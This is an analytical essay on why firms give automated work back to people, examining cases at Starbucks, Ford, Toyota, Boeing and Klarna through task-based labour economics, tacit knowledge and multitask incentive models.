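# Why firms reverse automation, and what the reversals show about the work

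## What counts as an automation reversal

In September 2025 Starbucks announced an app that would count the milk, syrups and other drink ingredients in its coffeehouses, a job baristas had been doing. Rogelberg reported in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* (2026) that the app often miscounted or mislabelled items, and that after nine months the company dropped it and baristas went back to counting.

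An automation reversal occurs when a firm gives work back to people after assigning it, or announcing that it would assign it, to a machine such as a welding robot or a chatbot. Car makers reversed some of their automation in the 1980s, and in 2025 and 2026 enough firms did the same with AI, especially in customer service and quality control, that the trend got the nickname "AI boomerang". Nobody has a good count of the cases. In *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts...* (Bussewitz, 2026), an executive at the testing company SHL says one reason is that firms undo the cuts quietly because shareholders may have loved them.

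Existing counts also use different units. Hong (2026), in *'AI rebounding'*, counts people, and reports that employers are asking back nearly 20% of the US workers whom AI replaced. The market research firm Forrester counts layoffs, and expects employers to reverse half of those they made for AI by rehiring offshore or at lower wages, according to Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*. An employer that lays off a clerk in Ohio because of AI and later hires another in Manila has reversed a layoff without asking anyone back. This is a reversal under the definition above because a person is doing the work again.

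A definition that follows the work also includes cases where nobody needs to be rehired. At Starbucks, counting stock was one task in a barista's shift, and the job losses from the reversal were at the vendor, a 30-person startup named NomadGo. Stanciuc (2026), in *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale*, reports that Starbucks told NomadGo on 3 April 2026 that it was scrapping the tool, by then in 11,300 stores, and that the startup cut a large part of its staff within days. The baristas learned of the decision about six weeks later.

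A reversal is different from what labour economists call "reinstatement", the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage over machines. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, trace this usage to the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. A company that automates its billing and then hires someone to audit the billing software has created a new task, which is reinstatement. If the auditor ends up redoing the bills by hand, that is a reversal. It can be hard to tell the two apart from outside the firm.

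### Four kinds of reversal

The clearest kind of reversal is the reinstated job, in which a firm removes the automated system or reduces its role and hires for the position it had cut. The Swedish payments company Klarna did this in 2025, when it began recruiting customer service staff again.

In other cases the firm keeps the machine and adds people beside it. Starbucks did this a year before it gave up on the stock counter. On Starbucks' *Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that the company had been cutting labour in its stores for a couple of years in the hope that equipment would make up for it, and that this assumption had proved wrong. Starbucks had tried extra staffing in 700 coffeehouses and had begun testing an algorithm that decides the order in which baristas make drinks. In the test locations, average café waits fell by two minutes, and three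 quarters of café orders at peak times took less than four minutes. Starbucks then combined the staffing and the algorithm in a single service model, due in more than 2,000 stores from May, and paused the wider rollout of its Siren equipment for cold drinks and food. The retreat was only partial, as CBS News quoted Niccol as saying that Siren was not something to roll out "across all 10,000 stores".

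In the same quarter, Starbucks added staff back, delayed the rollout of one machine and expanded the use of another, so "the technology failed" would be a poor summary. The figures come from a company promoting a turnaround to its investors, and they do not separate the effect of the staff from that of the algorithm. Ford belongs here too, because it hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI quality tools fell short, and it kept using AI.

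A firm can also cancel job cuts before they take effect, as Commonwealth Bank of Australia did in 2025 with some customer service redundancies. Such a case counts as a reversal because the firm had announced that a machine would take over the work. It is weaker evidence than the other cases because the workers never left, so nobody found out how well the machine would have worked without them.

A reversal is hardest to spot when the firm replaces an ambitious system with a simpler one that needs more human work, as Boeing did in assembling 777 fuselages. The firm can still truthfully say that it automates the process.

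### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most of these cases involve part of a job, so it helps to describe jobs as economists do, as bundles of tasks. A task is one unit of work, such as answering a billing question. Much of the trouble starts because machines take over tasks, while firms mostly hire and fire by the job.

Much of the later research builds on *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, in which Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) took a "machine's-eye" view of work and asked which tasks a computer could perform. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them as code. A routine task in this sense need not be dull or frequent. A bookkeeper's sums are routine, and so is moving a windshield into place on an assembly line. Driving through city traffic is nonroutine, although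 most adults do it without much thought.

Their model puts the two sorts of task into one production function:

$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} L_N^{\beta}$

Here $Q$ is output, $L_R$ is routine labour, $C$ is computer capital, $L_N$ is nonroutine labour, and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. Routine labour and computers simply add together, so one can replace the other unit for unit. Nonroutine labour multiplies the result. The value of a little more of it is

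$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial L_N} = \beta \left(\frac{L_R + C}{L_N}\right)^{1-\beta}$

which goes up as computers get cheaper and firms buy more of them. With $\beta$ at one half, doubling the routine input makes an extra hour of nonroutine work about 41% more valuable. And if $L_N$ falls to zero, output does too, however many computers the firm owns.

This model describes a whole economy, and its functional form was chosen for tractability, so it can't be used to calculate how many people a particular firm should keep. It does show why a firm makes a mistake if it removes an entire job because a machine can do the routine part. The firm cuts nonroutine labor ($L_N$) along with routine labor ($L_R$), just when nonroutine labor has become more valuable.

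In 2003, Autor and his co-authors listed city driving and reading the handwriting on a cheque among the things computers could not do. Machines now do both, because they learn from examples without anyone supplying the rules. The old boundary depended partly on how people programmed computers at the time. The explanations below differ in large part over how much of the remaining nonroutine work machines will learn to do.

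Another of their findings has held up better. Using US data for 1960 to 1998, Autor and colleagues estimated that changes in tasks could explain 60% of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers after 1970, and that almost half of this effect came from changes within occupations whose names stayed the same. A job title is therefore weak evidence of what a person does at work. A company that brings back its service agents may be hiring for a different job from the one it cut. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) points out that an occupation combines jobs with different task profiles, so service agents at two companies may also do different work.

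*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) describes a trade-off in how firms bundle tasks into jobs. A broad job requires more skills, so firms have to pay a higher wage for it. Splitting the job up saves on wages but adds hand-offs, which take time and coordination. Better AI affects both sides of this trade-off, so it can make jobs broader or narrower. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) adds that AI can pull one component out of a weak bundle and leave a narrower human job, while tasks that depend heavily on each other tend to stay together. A complaint call is plausibly a strong bundle, because whoever listens to the angry customer also has to find the billing error and decide about the refund. A firm that mistakes a strong bundle for a weak one is a good candidate for a reversal.

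Gupta and Kumar think this picture is going out of date. It assumes that automation takes over tasks one at a time and leaves the occupation with the rest. An AI agent receives a goal, plans the steps, uses the tools and delivers a finished product, so the hand-offs between tasks happen inside the software. Gupta and Kumar imagine a system that closes a company's monthly books at 80% of a human bookkeeper's quality, with one reviewer catching the remaining errors across fifty such agents. The firm would then have good reason to eliminate the bookkeeping jobs and keep a small team for exceptions. The example is hypothetical, and it depends on how easily that reviewer can find the errors. The cuts would be permanent if the errors were easy to see, but the firm would have to hire again if finding them meant redoing the books.

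### Tacit knowledge, proxy measures and residual work

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in their work but cannot fully put into words or rules. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, whom Autor and colleagues quote, gave the example of a driver's skill, which schooling in the theory of the car cannot replace.

Tacit knowledge is different from unwritten work, which a job requires in practice but which appears in no job description, procedure or measure. Some unwritten work rests on tacit knowledge. Sensing that a colleague is upset probably does, and a Forrester analyst mentions it to Bussewitz as an example of what companies overlook. But a lot of unwritten work would be easy to write down, and nobody has. Experts told Bussewitz that companies often document even their bookkeeping and data-processing procedures badly. A few weeks of interviews might fix that, but would help much less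 with what the driver knows.

A proxy measure is a quantity that a firm tracks because the thing it cares about is hard to measure. Starbucks wants people to enjoy their visit, for example, and it can time whether their coffee arrives within four minutes. For the stock-counting app, the proxy was product availability, one of Niccol's main measures of progress in the stores. Starbucks said in February 2026 that the app had improved availability. Reuters reported that same month that the app was confusing similar types of milk or missing them altogether (Cunningham). Both can be true, because availability depends on deliveries and sales, and a store can have plenty of oat milk while its staff spend the morning correcting the count.

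Residual work is the cases and duties left to people after a machine takes the rest. When cash machines took over paying out banknotes, tellers still had signatures to verify and customers to chat with. Autor and colleagues note that the machines supplanted many of the teller's functions even though they could do neither of these things. Even a long list of what a machine cannot do therefore does not show that the firm will want its people back. It also matters whether anyone is still there to do the residual work, and whether customers notice when nobody is.

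### Five explanations and what each predicts

Why do firms reverse? There are five main answers.

1. The job included unwritten work, and the firm found this out only when the people who did it had gone.
2. The firm judged the machine by proxy measures, such as cost per call, that left out quality or missed damage that showed up later.
3. The organisation was not ready: the tool could have worked, but the firm lacked the data, procedures or training to use it.
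4. The firm adopted the technology before it was good enough, and a later version may well succeed.
5. No machine ever did the work, because the firm cut jobs expecting that AI would take them over (an anticipatory cut) or gave AI as the reason for a cut it made on other grounds.

Several of these can apply to one case, as the stock counter illustrates. Carl Addison, a shift supervisor with nine years at Starbucks, told Rogelberg that the app "started off not particularly accurate and got less accurate over time". The poor start suggests that the technology came too early. The decline is more surprising, since a new product would be expected to improve with use, and it may have had more to do with conditions in the stores, which had to rearrange their storage rooms to suit the app. Santiago Gallino, a professor of operations at the Wharton business school, blamed pressure on retailers to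 be seen using AI before it can give them concrete returns. Starbucks told Reuters that it wanted to standardise how its coffeehouses count stock. NomadGo's chief executive attributed the decision to a change of leadership and strategy, which fits none of the five. Both companies have reputations to protect, so neither account is strong evidence of the cause.

Still, in their pure forms the explanations lead one to expect different things.

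| Explanation | Who comes back | To do what | Does the reversal last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten work | Experienced people, ideally the same ones | The duties nobody had listed, and the odd cases | Until someone records the work or a machine learns it |
| Poor measures | People who deal with customers or check quality | Whatever the measure left out | As long as the firm keeps watching quality |
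| Unready organisation | People who know the old process, plus trainers | Run the old process while the firm repairs its data and procedures | No; the same tool may return |
| Technology too early | Anyone who can do the task | The same task as before | Until a better version arrives |
| Never automated | Often cheaper staff, perhaps offshore | Much the same job, perhaps under a new title | Depends on budgets more than on AI |

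The column on who comes back is probably the most useful, because outsiders can sometimes observe this. A firm that pays extra to recover its veterans acts as though they knew something it needed. A firm that refills the posts abroad at lower wages, as Forrester expects many to do, seems more likely to have wanted a smaller wage bill all along. Pay is unreliable evidence, however. The workers in Hong's report are demanding more money to return, but that doesn't mean firms have agreed to pay it.

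It takes years to find out whether a reversal lasts, and each task has to be judged separately because a firm can abandon automation for one task while adopting it for another. Starbucks baristas now count the milk by hand. Meanwhile, the company's growth plan for 2027 includes AI that helps them take drive-thru orders, as Cansler reported in *4 operations moves behind Starbucks' 2027 growth plan* (2026).

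## Explanation one: the job included unwritten work

Before a firm can automate a job, someone has to describe what the job consists of, usually starting from documents such as a procedure manual or a list of design requirements. The first explanation for reversals is that these documents leave out part of the work.

The argument has six steps:

1. People who are good at a job know things they cannot put into words, and they do things that nobody has written down.
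2. Any written account of the job therefore covers only part of it.
3. Engineers design the machine from the written account, so the machine does only that part.
4. The rest falls to whoever is still there, and it includes the hardest cases.
5. These people get less practice than before, so they become worse at the hard cases.
6. Quality falls, sometimes years later, and the firm goes looking for people who know the job.

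### Polanyi, Autor and Bainbridge

This explanation starts with Polanyi's claim in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His main example is recognizing a face. Most people can pick out a friend among thousands of strangers but can't say which features they went by. A witness given a police collection of noses and chins can often put together a fair likeness, but still can't explain how.

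In an earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi used the example of a cyclist, who stays upright by steering into each fall. The rule for how sharply to turn is

$\frac{1}{r} = \frac{g \tan\theta}{v^2}$

where $r$ is the radius of the turn, $\theta$ is the angle at which the bicycle leans, $v$ is its speed and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed, the same lean calls for a turn only a quarter as sharp. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and learning it doesn't stop anyone from falling off.

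The example also shows a gap in the argument, because someone else may be able to explain a skill that the worker can't. Cyclists can't state the rule, but physicists can, and engineers can use it to build a bicycle that balances itself.

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), Autor relies on the stronger claim that nobody can state the rules. He argues that automation stalls at work that takes judgement or common sense because programmers have no rules to write down, as with the nonroutine tasks in his 2003 paper. His examples include cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl and recognising a bird from a glimpse. He says engineers can get round this by simplifying the surroundings until the machine needs little judgement, or by letting the machine infer the rules from examples. A later section discusses whether AI can acquire tacit knowledge from examples.

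Steps four and five come from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they didn't know how to automate. Operators also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at watching, since even a motivated person can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over is even harder, because something unusual is happening and the operator may not have run the plant by hand for months.

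The last step is delayed because the first operators of an automated plant learned the process by running it manually, and the firm can rely on their skill for years. Their successors have only watched the automated system run. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may require the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge's argument applies even to skills that someone could write down in full, because those fade without practice too. But it depends on the stakes. She was thinking of process plants and aircraft, where one badly handled failure can cost more than years of wages. A firm that loses only a refund on each of its rare hard cases may reasonably let the skill fade.

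### The hotel doorman

Managers mostly know the argument through the example of a hotel doorman. The advertising executive Rory Sutherland coined the phrase "doorman fallacy" in his book *Alchemy* (2019), and the marketing lecturer Gediminas Lipnickas retells the example in *Stuff*. A consultant sees only that the doorman opens the door, and recommends replacing him with an automatic door. But the doorman also hails taxis, looks after regular guests and deters people who might cause trouble, and his presence makes the hotel seem grander.

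The doorman's unwritten work could easily have been written down, because very little of it depends on tacit knowledge. Lipnickas lists most of the duties in one sentence, and the consultant could have learned them by sitting in the lobby for an afternoon. Perhaps only the knack of spotting trouble would be hard to explain.

It doesn't show that the hotel should keep the doorman, either. Let $w$ be his yearly wage, $c$ the yearly cost of an automatic door, and $U$ the yearly value to the hotel of everything he does besides opening the door. The hotel gains by replacing him if

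$w - c > U$

The consultant's mistake is to set $U$ at zero. If the doorman costs $45,000 and the door $5,000, his unlisted duties have to be worth at least $40,000 to justify keeping him. They may well be in a grand hotel, but plenty of ordinary hotels have no doorman and show no sign of needing one. People who collect examples of the fallacy find the cases where $U$ was large, because a hotel that replaces its doorman without problems doesn't make the news.

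### Working to rule

This explanation can easily become circular. After any reversal, one can say that the job must have included unwritten work, and then cite the reversal as proof. Evidence from disputes that didn't involve machines helps avoid this problem.

In a work-to-rule, employees put pressure on their employer by following its written procedures exactly and doing nothing more. The tactic works because the procedures don't describe the whole job. The political scientist James C. Scott gives two examples in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). When Paris taxi drivers had a grievance, they would all start obeying the whole traffic code, which brought the city's traffic to a halt. At Caterpillar, which makes construction equipment, workers dropped the faster methods they had devised and went back to the engineers' procedures, knowing that this would slow the work and lower its quality.

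In one such dispute, in 1972, British rail unions told their members to work strictly to the rule book, and train services were soon in disarray. The Court of Appeal held that workers who obeyed their employer's rules in order to disrupt the service were breaking their contracts. The railway was evidently paying them for work that the rule book did not describe.

It is harder to say how much unwritten work the employer was paying for. The unions also banned overtime, so some of the disruption came from shorter hours. Employers also write some rules mainly to protect themselves if something goes wrong, and hardly expect anyone to follow all of them. A work-to-rule also can't show how much of the missing work is tacit, since a guard who knows which check to skip on a dry morning could probably explain it in a minute.

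### Ford's "gray beards"

In June 2026, Ford executives told reporters that the company had added 350 veteran engineers, whom it calls "gray beards", because it had relied too heavily on AI for quality. Ford added them over three years. Some had worked there before, and others came from suppliers (Rogelberg, *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*, 2026).

These engineers have no daily production schedule to meet. They run mandatory weekly design reviews, where they look for possible part failures before the drawings reach a factory. They also train younger engineers and have reworked the AI tools that had disappointed the company.

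Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said that Ford had mistakenly expected introducing AI and "ingesting the design requirements that we had" to be enough to produce a high-quality product, according to Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark*. His account closely matches the unwritten-work explanation, because design requirements are the written part of an engineer's knowledge. They might specify the load a bracket has to bear, but an engineer who has worked on three generations of the same truck might also know that the bracket tends to crack near one bolt hole after a few winters. A tool can't learn this from the requirements unless someone has included it.

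Poon also said that many veterans had left before Ford could use their knowledge to improve the tools. Kumar Galhotra, Ford's chief operating officer, told Bloomberg that the automated quality systems had not been delivering the expected results, Quartz reported. They did especially badly with limited or incomplete data, according to CBT News.

Noble (2026), in *Q&A*, asked Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, how the need for the veterans had become clear. Farley brought up low-pressure casting, in which gas pushes molten metal up into a mould. He said that technology cannot substitute for this know-how, and that it was scarce at companies like Ford and in their supply chain. This may be why Ford was willing to hire from suppliers. An outsider could hardly know the unwritten side of a particular job at Ford but could know a lot about casting.

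It is less clear that Ford gave much work back from machines to people. Its best-known AI system uses smartphones on the assembly line to check things like hose and electrical connections, and alerts the operator if one looks wrong. Rosenholtz reported 900 AI cameras in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, and Ford told Rogelberg that it had more than 1,000 across 33 plants. The veterans work on designs, long before assembly, so they did not take over from the cameras. Ford is adding more of these systems.

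Ford's AI does better than its experts at some tasks. An engine test produces complicated traces, and Ford collects hundreds a day. A person struggles to spot one that differs slightly from the rest. Poon said in Ford's *I'm the VP of Vehicle Hardware Engineering. For Me, Quality is Personal* (2026) that AI picks out such anomalies efficiently and can analyse more than a human expert normally can.

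Farley also told Noble that Ford's plants in Mexico, which are among its best at following processes and solving problems, often use 10 to 100 times as many AI tokens (the units for measuring language model use) as some of its other North American plants. He thinks well-run plants use AI to get even better. If so, the correlation doesn't show that AI raised quality, but the pattern would be odd if AI were the source of Ford's trouble.

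### Ford's ranking and its recalls

Ford told the story of the gray beards in the week it came top of the mass-market brands in the Initial Quality Study, a yearly survey by the research firm JD Power. It had last done so in 2010. It would be natural to credit the veterans, but Ford changed a great deal else in the same years. In its own account, Ford (2026) also lists the following:

- In 2023 it put vehicle engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality into one organisation.
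- It replaced about two thirds of the senior leaders in its industrial system.
- It brought suppliers into development earlier, and credits this with a 30% fall in launch problems in a year.
- It overhauled how it tests software.

The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) mentions a new 40-person software quality team and more than 100,000 automated tests, which use AI. At its Essex engine plant, Ford now takes finished engines apart every day to look for wear. No one outside the company can separate the effects of these changes, and Ford may not be able to either.

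The survey results suggest that software accounted for much of Ford's improvement. JD Power (2026) counts problems per 100 vehicles in the first 90 days of ownership, using repair records and answers from 78,514 buyers and lessees. Ford had 152 problems per 100 vehicles, 41 fewer than the year before. The industry average fell by 17, from 192 to 175, and better cupholders contributed more to that than any other single change. Ford says its biggest gain was in infotainment (such as screens and phone connections), where it did 11 points better than the industry average. If those points are also problems per 100 vehicles, infotainment makes up nearly half of Ford's 23-point lead over the industry. Veterans who review casting designs probably had little to do with the infotainment result.

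The survey also covers only 90 days. Poon said Ford wants its engines and transmissions to last at least 15 years or 225,000 miles, and 90 days is less than 2% of those 15 years. The failures that an experienced employee is most likely to foresee, such as a bearing that wears too fast, would mostly come later.

Recalls are a better measure of such failures, and Ford has had many. It issued 152 in 2025, an industry record, according to *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts issued this year* (Wehner and Genovese, 2025). By December 2026 the two-year total had reached 249, covering 28 million vehicles, according to *Ford's Major Quality Control Issues Were Linked To 2 Recent Deaths* (Kalmowitz, 2026). If the two years are 2025 and 2026, that leaves 97 for 2026, which is much lower but still high. Recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, Rogelberg reported,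 and in June 2026 the company still expected more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs for the year. Farley says warranty and recall costs are coming down.

Galhotra answers that recalls lag behind quality because they mostly concern cars that Ford designed before the changes. This is plausible, because UAW-Ford's *Quality Leadership Message* (2026), a notice to union workers, attributes Ford's bad reputation partly to the durability of older engines and transmissions and the unstable launches of the 2020 and 2021 model years. But if Galhotra is right, recalls can't yet show that the veterans have helped. The lag also counts against the claim that AI caused the recalls. OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes Ford's defects as a direct consequence of its use of AI, but this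 is hard to believe of engines that Ford designed many years ago.

### Did AI replace Ford's engineers?

In the popular story, Ford fired its engineers, gave their work to AI and then had to hire them back. Ziegler (2026) reported roughly this in *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs*. If it were true, this would be one of the clearest automation reversals on record.

Reporters who covered Poon's remarks disagreed on how the veterans departed. CBT News wrote that Ford "let go" of them, while Fox Business and Quartz wrote that they had left. In their direct quotes, Poon says only that Ford had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers. The Next Web described him as vague about why they left.

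Ford's record of job cuts is more informative:

- **December 2020.** Steven Penkevich, who had developed petrol engines at Ford for 36 years, took early retirement at 59. He said the work had come to feel like being on a maintenance crew, according to Fox Business' *Gas engines, and the people behind them, are cast aside*.
- **Summer 2021.** Ford offered buyouts to about 1,000 employees as it reduced its work on combustion engines, as Ford Authority (2022) reported.
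- **August 2022.** Ford cut 2,000 salaried and 1,000 contract jobs, including many in its large workforce of combustion engineers. Krisher (2022), in *Ford is cutting 3,000 jobs in bid to lower costs*, reported that the company wanted to lower its costs and move to electric vehicles. "We have skills that don't work anymore," Farley had said that July.
- **June 2023.** Several hundred more salaried jobs went, mostly in engineering and for the same reasons, according to Michigan Public's *Ford cutting several hundred white-collar jobs to reduce cost* (2023).

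Ford has cut about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020, according to The Next Web. Its stated reasons fit the timing, though companies don't always give their real ones. The largest round came three months before the release of ChatGPT, and the people Ford cut were experts in a kind of engine it expected to stop developing.

So the engineers had most likely left through retirements, buyouts and layoffs that would have happened anyway, and Ford then relied on AI. Managers may have worried less about losing them because they expected the tools to be enough, and Poon's "mistakenly" hints at this. But a carmaker without AI would also have had trouble after losing so many people who understood its engines.

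The word "rehired" is doubtful too. Ford told Rosenholtz that it had added the 350 specialists "through internal promotions or new talent". In its own release, Ford reported hiring roughly 300 veterans in vehicle engineering, so promotions may account for some of the difference. Even if all 350 had come back from outside, they would equal less than 7% of the salaried jobs Ford had shed. The hiring goes back about three years from June 2026, so it must have begun around the time Ford was cutting engineers in the summer of 2023. Ford seems to have been seeking particular knowledge more than trying to restore its old headcount.

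Ford is therefore better evidence that experience matters than that automation failed. The case is also unfinished. Rosenholtz remarks that the veterans are in effect training their own replacements, because part of their job is to improve the AI. If the explanation is right, Ford will need them for as long as they have knowledge that the tools lack.

### Toyota's crankshaft forge

Toyota brought back some manual work, though no machine failure had prompted it. In April 2014, The Japan Times reported that workers had replaced robots in a corner of Honsha, Toyota's oldest plant, and were hammering hot metal into crankshafts. Mitsuru Kawai, a company veteran of about 50 years, ran the project at the request of Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda. According to NZ Herald, Toyota had set up about 100 manual workspaces in its Japanese factories over three years.

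The aim was for workers to learn how a part is made, then use that knowledge to reprogram the machines. Kawai said that to master a machine "you have to have the knowledge and the skills to teach the machine". Bainbridge had suggested a milder version thirty years earlier, in which operators would control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift to keep their skills up.

Kawai wanted better processes as well as practised workers. A machine that forges every crankshaft the same way wastes the same amount of steel on each one, and someone who only feeds it parts has little chance to notice the waste. Takahiro Fujimoto, a professor at the University of Tokyo, said, "Fully automated machines don't evolve on their own." Finding small improvements is a good example of unwritten work, because the forge can meet its production target for years after people stop looking for them.

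At Honsha, material waste from making crankshafts fell by about 10%, and the production line became 96% shorter than it had been three years before. A shorter line doesn't show that workers made more crankshafts per hour or that each one cost less, since a line can also shrink when someone removes the conveyors and storage space between machines. The results also come from an area that Kawai himself supervised, during a three-year freeze on building new car plants that followed Toyota's recall of more than 10 million vehicles. Toyota's people had more time to improve production then than in the years of fast growth, whether or not they worked by hand.

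Toyota never meant to do without robots. At its Motomachi plant, 760 of them took part in 96% of the production process, and Kawai said he would gladly install a machine that always made perfect products. The manual lines were more a form of training than a new way of building cars. If Toyota really did use the lessons from those lines to reprogram its machines, the workers had turned at least some of their knowledge into instructions. The Honsha case therefore supports the claim that firms overlook unwritten work, but it is also some evidence against Autor's stronger premise that nobody can state the rules.

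### Boeing's fuselage robots

The fuselage of a Boeing 777 contains tens of thousands of fasteners, which mechanics used to install with handheld tools. In 2015 Boeing gave the job to robots from KUKA Systems, a company with long experience in car making. The robots worked in tandem on the inside and outside of upright panels, drilling holes and fastening the panels together.

Johnsson and Shukovsky reported in *Boeing Sends In the Humans After Robots Botch 777 Jet Assembly* (2019) that Boeing struggled to synchronize the two sides. Overtime rose, and workers had to finish some jobs after the jets had left the factory.

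In mid-2019 Boeing began replacing the robots on the forward and aft sections with a simpler system called flex tracks. Mechanics attach flexible rails to the aircraft's skin, automatic drills move along the rails to make the holes, and the mechanics insert the fasteners by hand. So machines still drilled through the metal, one of the most physically demanding parts of the job. Robots also still assemble the middle section of the fuselage and do some of the work on the 777X's wings, according to *777 Quality Information*, a page where Boeing defends the aircraft's safety.

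Boeing may belong at least partly with the firms that adopted a technology too early. Keeping two robots in step is an ordinary control problem that a better machine might solve, and the robots' success on the middle section supports this reading. Tacit knowledge may also explain some of the failure. In hand riveting, one mechanic drives the rivet while a partner holds a steel bar against its other end, and the two adjust to each other by feel, which the robots perhaps lacked.

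Boeing also made the work easier, which is the first of Autor's two ways around the obstacle, by replacing some of the rivets with fasteners that are simpler to install. It had already begun to make panels with features such as pilot holes that line up with each other, so workers no longer needed large fixed frames to align them and fitting a fuselage together took less skill.

Boeing returned a single task to its mechanics and planned no change in total staffing for the 777. Its spokesman said that the new method needed less handwork and less rework than the robots had. The system that Boeing had intended to replace manual riveting thus took more handwork than one in which mechanics insert the fasteners themselves. The robots had created unwritten work, which the mechanics did on overtime.

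## Explanation two: the measures left out quality

The second explanation is that reversals come from metric myopia, the habit of deciding by what is measured now and neglecting the rest. A firm may know that a job takes patience with confused customers and still lose that patience when it automates, because patience doesn't appear in the reports its managers read.

Interviewing the staff might fill the gaps in a job description, but it wouldn't solve this problem. The firm may have a complete list of what its agents do and still be unable to tell how well they do half of it.

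### Rewarding one task out of two

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained how a one-sided measure does harm. In many earlier models, the worker had a single task, so the employer only had to decide how strongly to reward it. In their model, the worker had several tasks, some easier to measure than others.

In a simplified version of their model, a customer service agent puts effort $s$ into speed and effort $c$ into care, such as checking that the customer has understood. Both stand for effort beyond the minimum that keeps the agent employed. The firm can time the calls, so it pays a reward $\alpha$ for each unit of speed. It can't observe care and pays nothing for it, but the agent takes some pride in it, worth $b$ per unit. The strain of the work is

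$\frac{1}{2}s^2 + \frac{1}{2}c^2 + ksc$

where $k$, between 0 and 1, is how much effort on one task adds to the strain of the other. An agent who weighs the rewards against the strain chooses

$s = \frac{\alpha - kb}{1-k^2}, \qquad c = \frac{b - k\alpha}{1-k^2}$

so care falls as the reward for speed goes up. Suppose $b$ is 1 and $k$ is one half. With a reward of one half, the agent puts in one unit of care and no extra speed. With a reward of 1, the agent puts in two thirds of a unit of each. At 2, speed reaches two units and care is down to zero. The agent is now working twice as hard as at the start, and a manager who looks only at call times would be delighted.

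The best reward for the firm is

$\alpha^* = \frac{B_s - kB_c}{1 + r\sigma^2(1-k^2)}$

Here $B_s$ and $B_c$ are what an extra unit of speed and of care are worth to the firm, $r$ is the agent's dislike of risk, and $\sigma^2$ is the random noise in the measure of speed. The denominator reflects an older point, that pay shouldn't depend heavily on luck. The numerator accounts for the second task. Even a firm that can time its calls perfectly should subtract the value of the care that the reward drives out. If $k$ is one half and speed and care are worth the same, that firm's best reward is half of what speed is worth. If care is worth twice as much as speed, the firm should just pay a flat wage. Holmström and Milgrom applied the argument to proposals to pay teachers by test scores, which might lead teachers to neglect their pupils' curiosity.

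Weak incentives are best when the unmeasured work is valuable, competes with the measured work for attention, and gets some effort even without a reward. They make less sense when doing one kind of work well makes the other easier. An agent who knows the refund rules thoroughly is probably both faster and more careful, so rewarding speed may do no harm.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggested dividing tasks between workers by how easy the tasks are to measure, with strong rewards for the worker whose tasks are easy to measure and a flat wage for the other. A firm that uses a chatbot for simple questions and salaried staff for complaints has roughly this arrangement. It works only if the firm can tell a simple question from a complaint before anyone has dealt with it.

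A measure can also stop tracking quality once people aim at it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when policymakers try to use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but Goodhart's law is now better known in the wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In a call centre without targets, short calls may well be a sign that the agents know the product. Once the firm rewards short calls, agents can also get them by transferring every difficult customer. (The same thing happens when developers train AI on proxy measures, which a later section covers.)

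### Choosing between a person and a bot

The multitask model fits the manager who buys a chatbot better than the chatbot, because a chatbot has no pride in its work and doesn't get tired. If the manager's budget report shows cost per contact every month, but lost customers appear a year later in another department's figures, the manager is strongly rewarded for cutting costs and not for keeping customers.

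Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Person | Bot |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per contact | $5 | $1 |
| Customers lost after a contact | 2% | 4% |
| Cost of those losses, at $300 a customer | $6 | $12 |
| True cost per contact | $11 | $13 |

The bot looks 80% cheaper in the budget report, but costs the firm 18% more.

The bot would be the better choice if the numbers were slightly different. It saves $4 a contact, so if a customer is worth $300, the bot saves the firm money as long as it loses less than 1.33 percentage points more customers than a person does. If it loses 2 points more, it is still the better choice when a customer is worth less than $200. A shop that sells phone cases could sensibly choose the bot, while a private bank might be better off with a person.

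The averages also don't show that splitting contacts between people and the bot can be better than using either alone. Suppose two thirds of contacts are easy, and the person and the bot each lose 1% of those customers. On the hard third, the person loses 4% and the bot loses 10%. The overall loss rates are still 2% for the person and 4% for the bot. If the bot takes the easy contacts, at a true cost of $4 each, and people take the hard ones, at $17, the average cost is about $8.33. A firm in this position that discovers its mistake should add people and keep the bot.

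### Klarna's chatbot

In February 2024 Klarna announced that an AI assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, about two thirds of the total. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. CX Dive reported that chats took less than two minutes on average. Reuters' *Sweden's Klarna says AI chatbots help shrink headcount* (2024) gives the earlier average as 11 minutes. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, put it at about 14 in *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, a podcast by Sequoia Capital, a Klarna investor.

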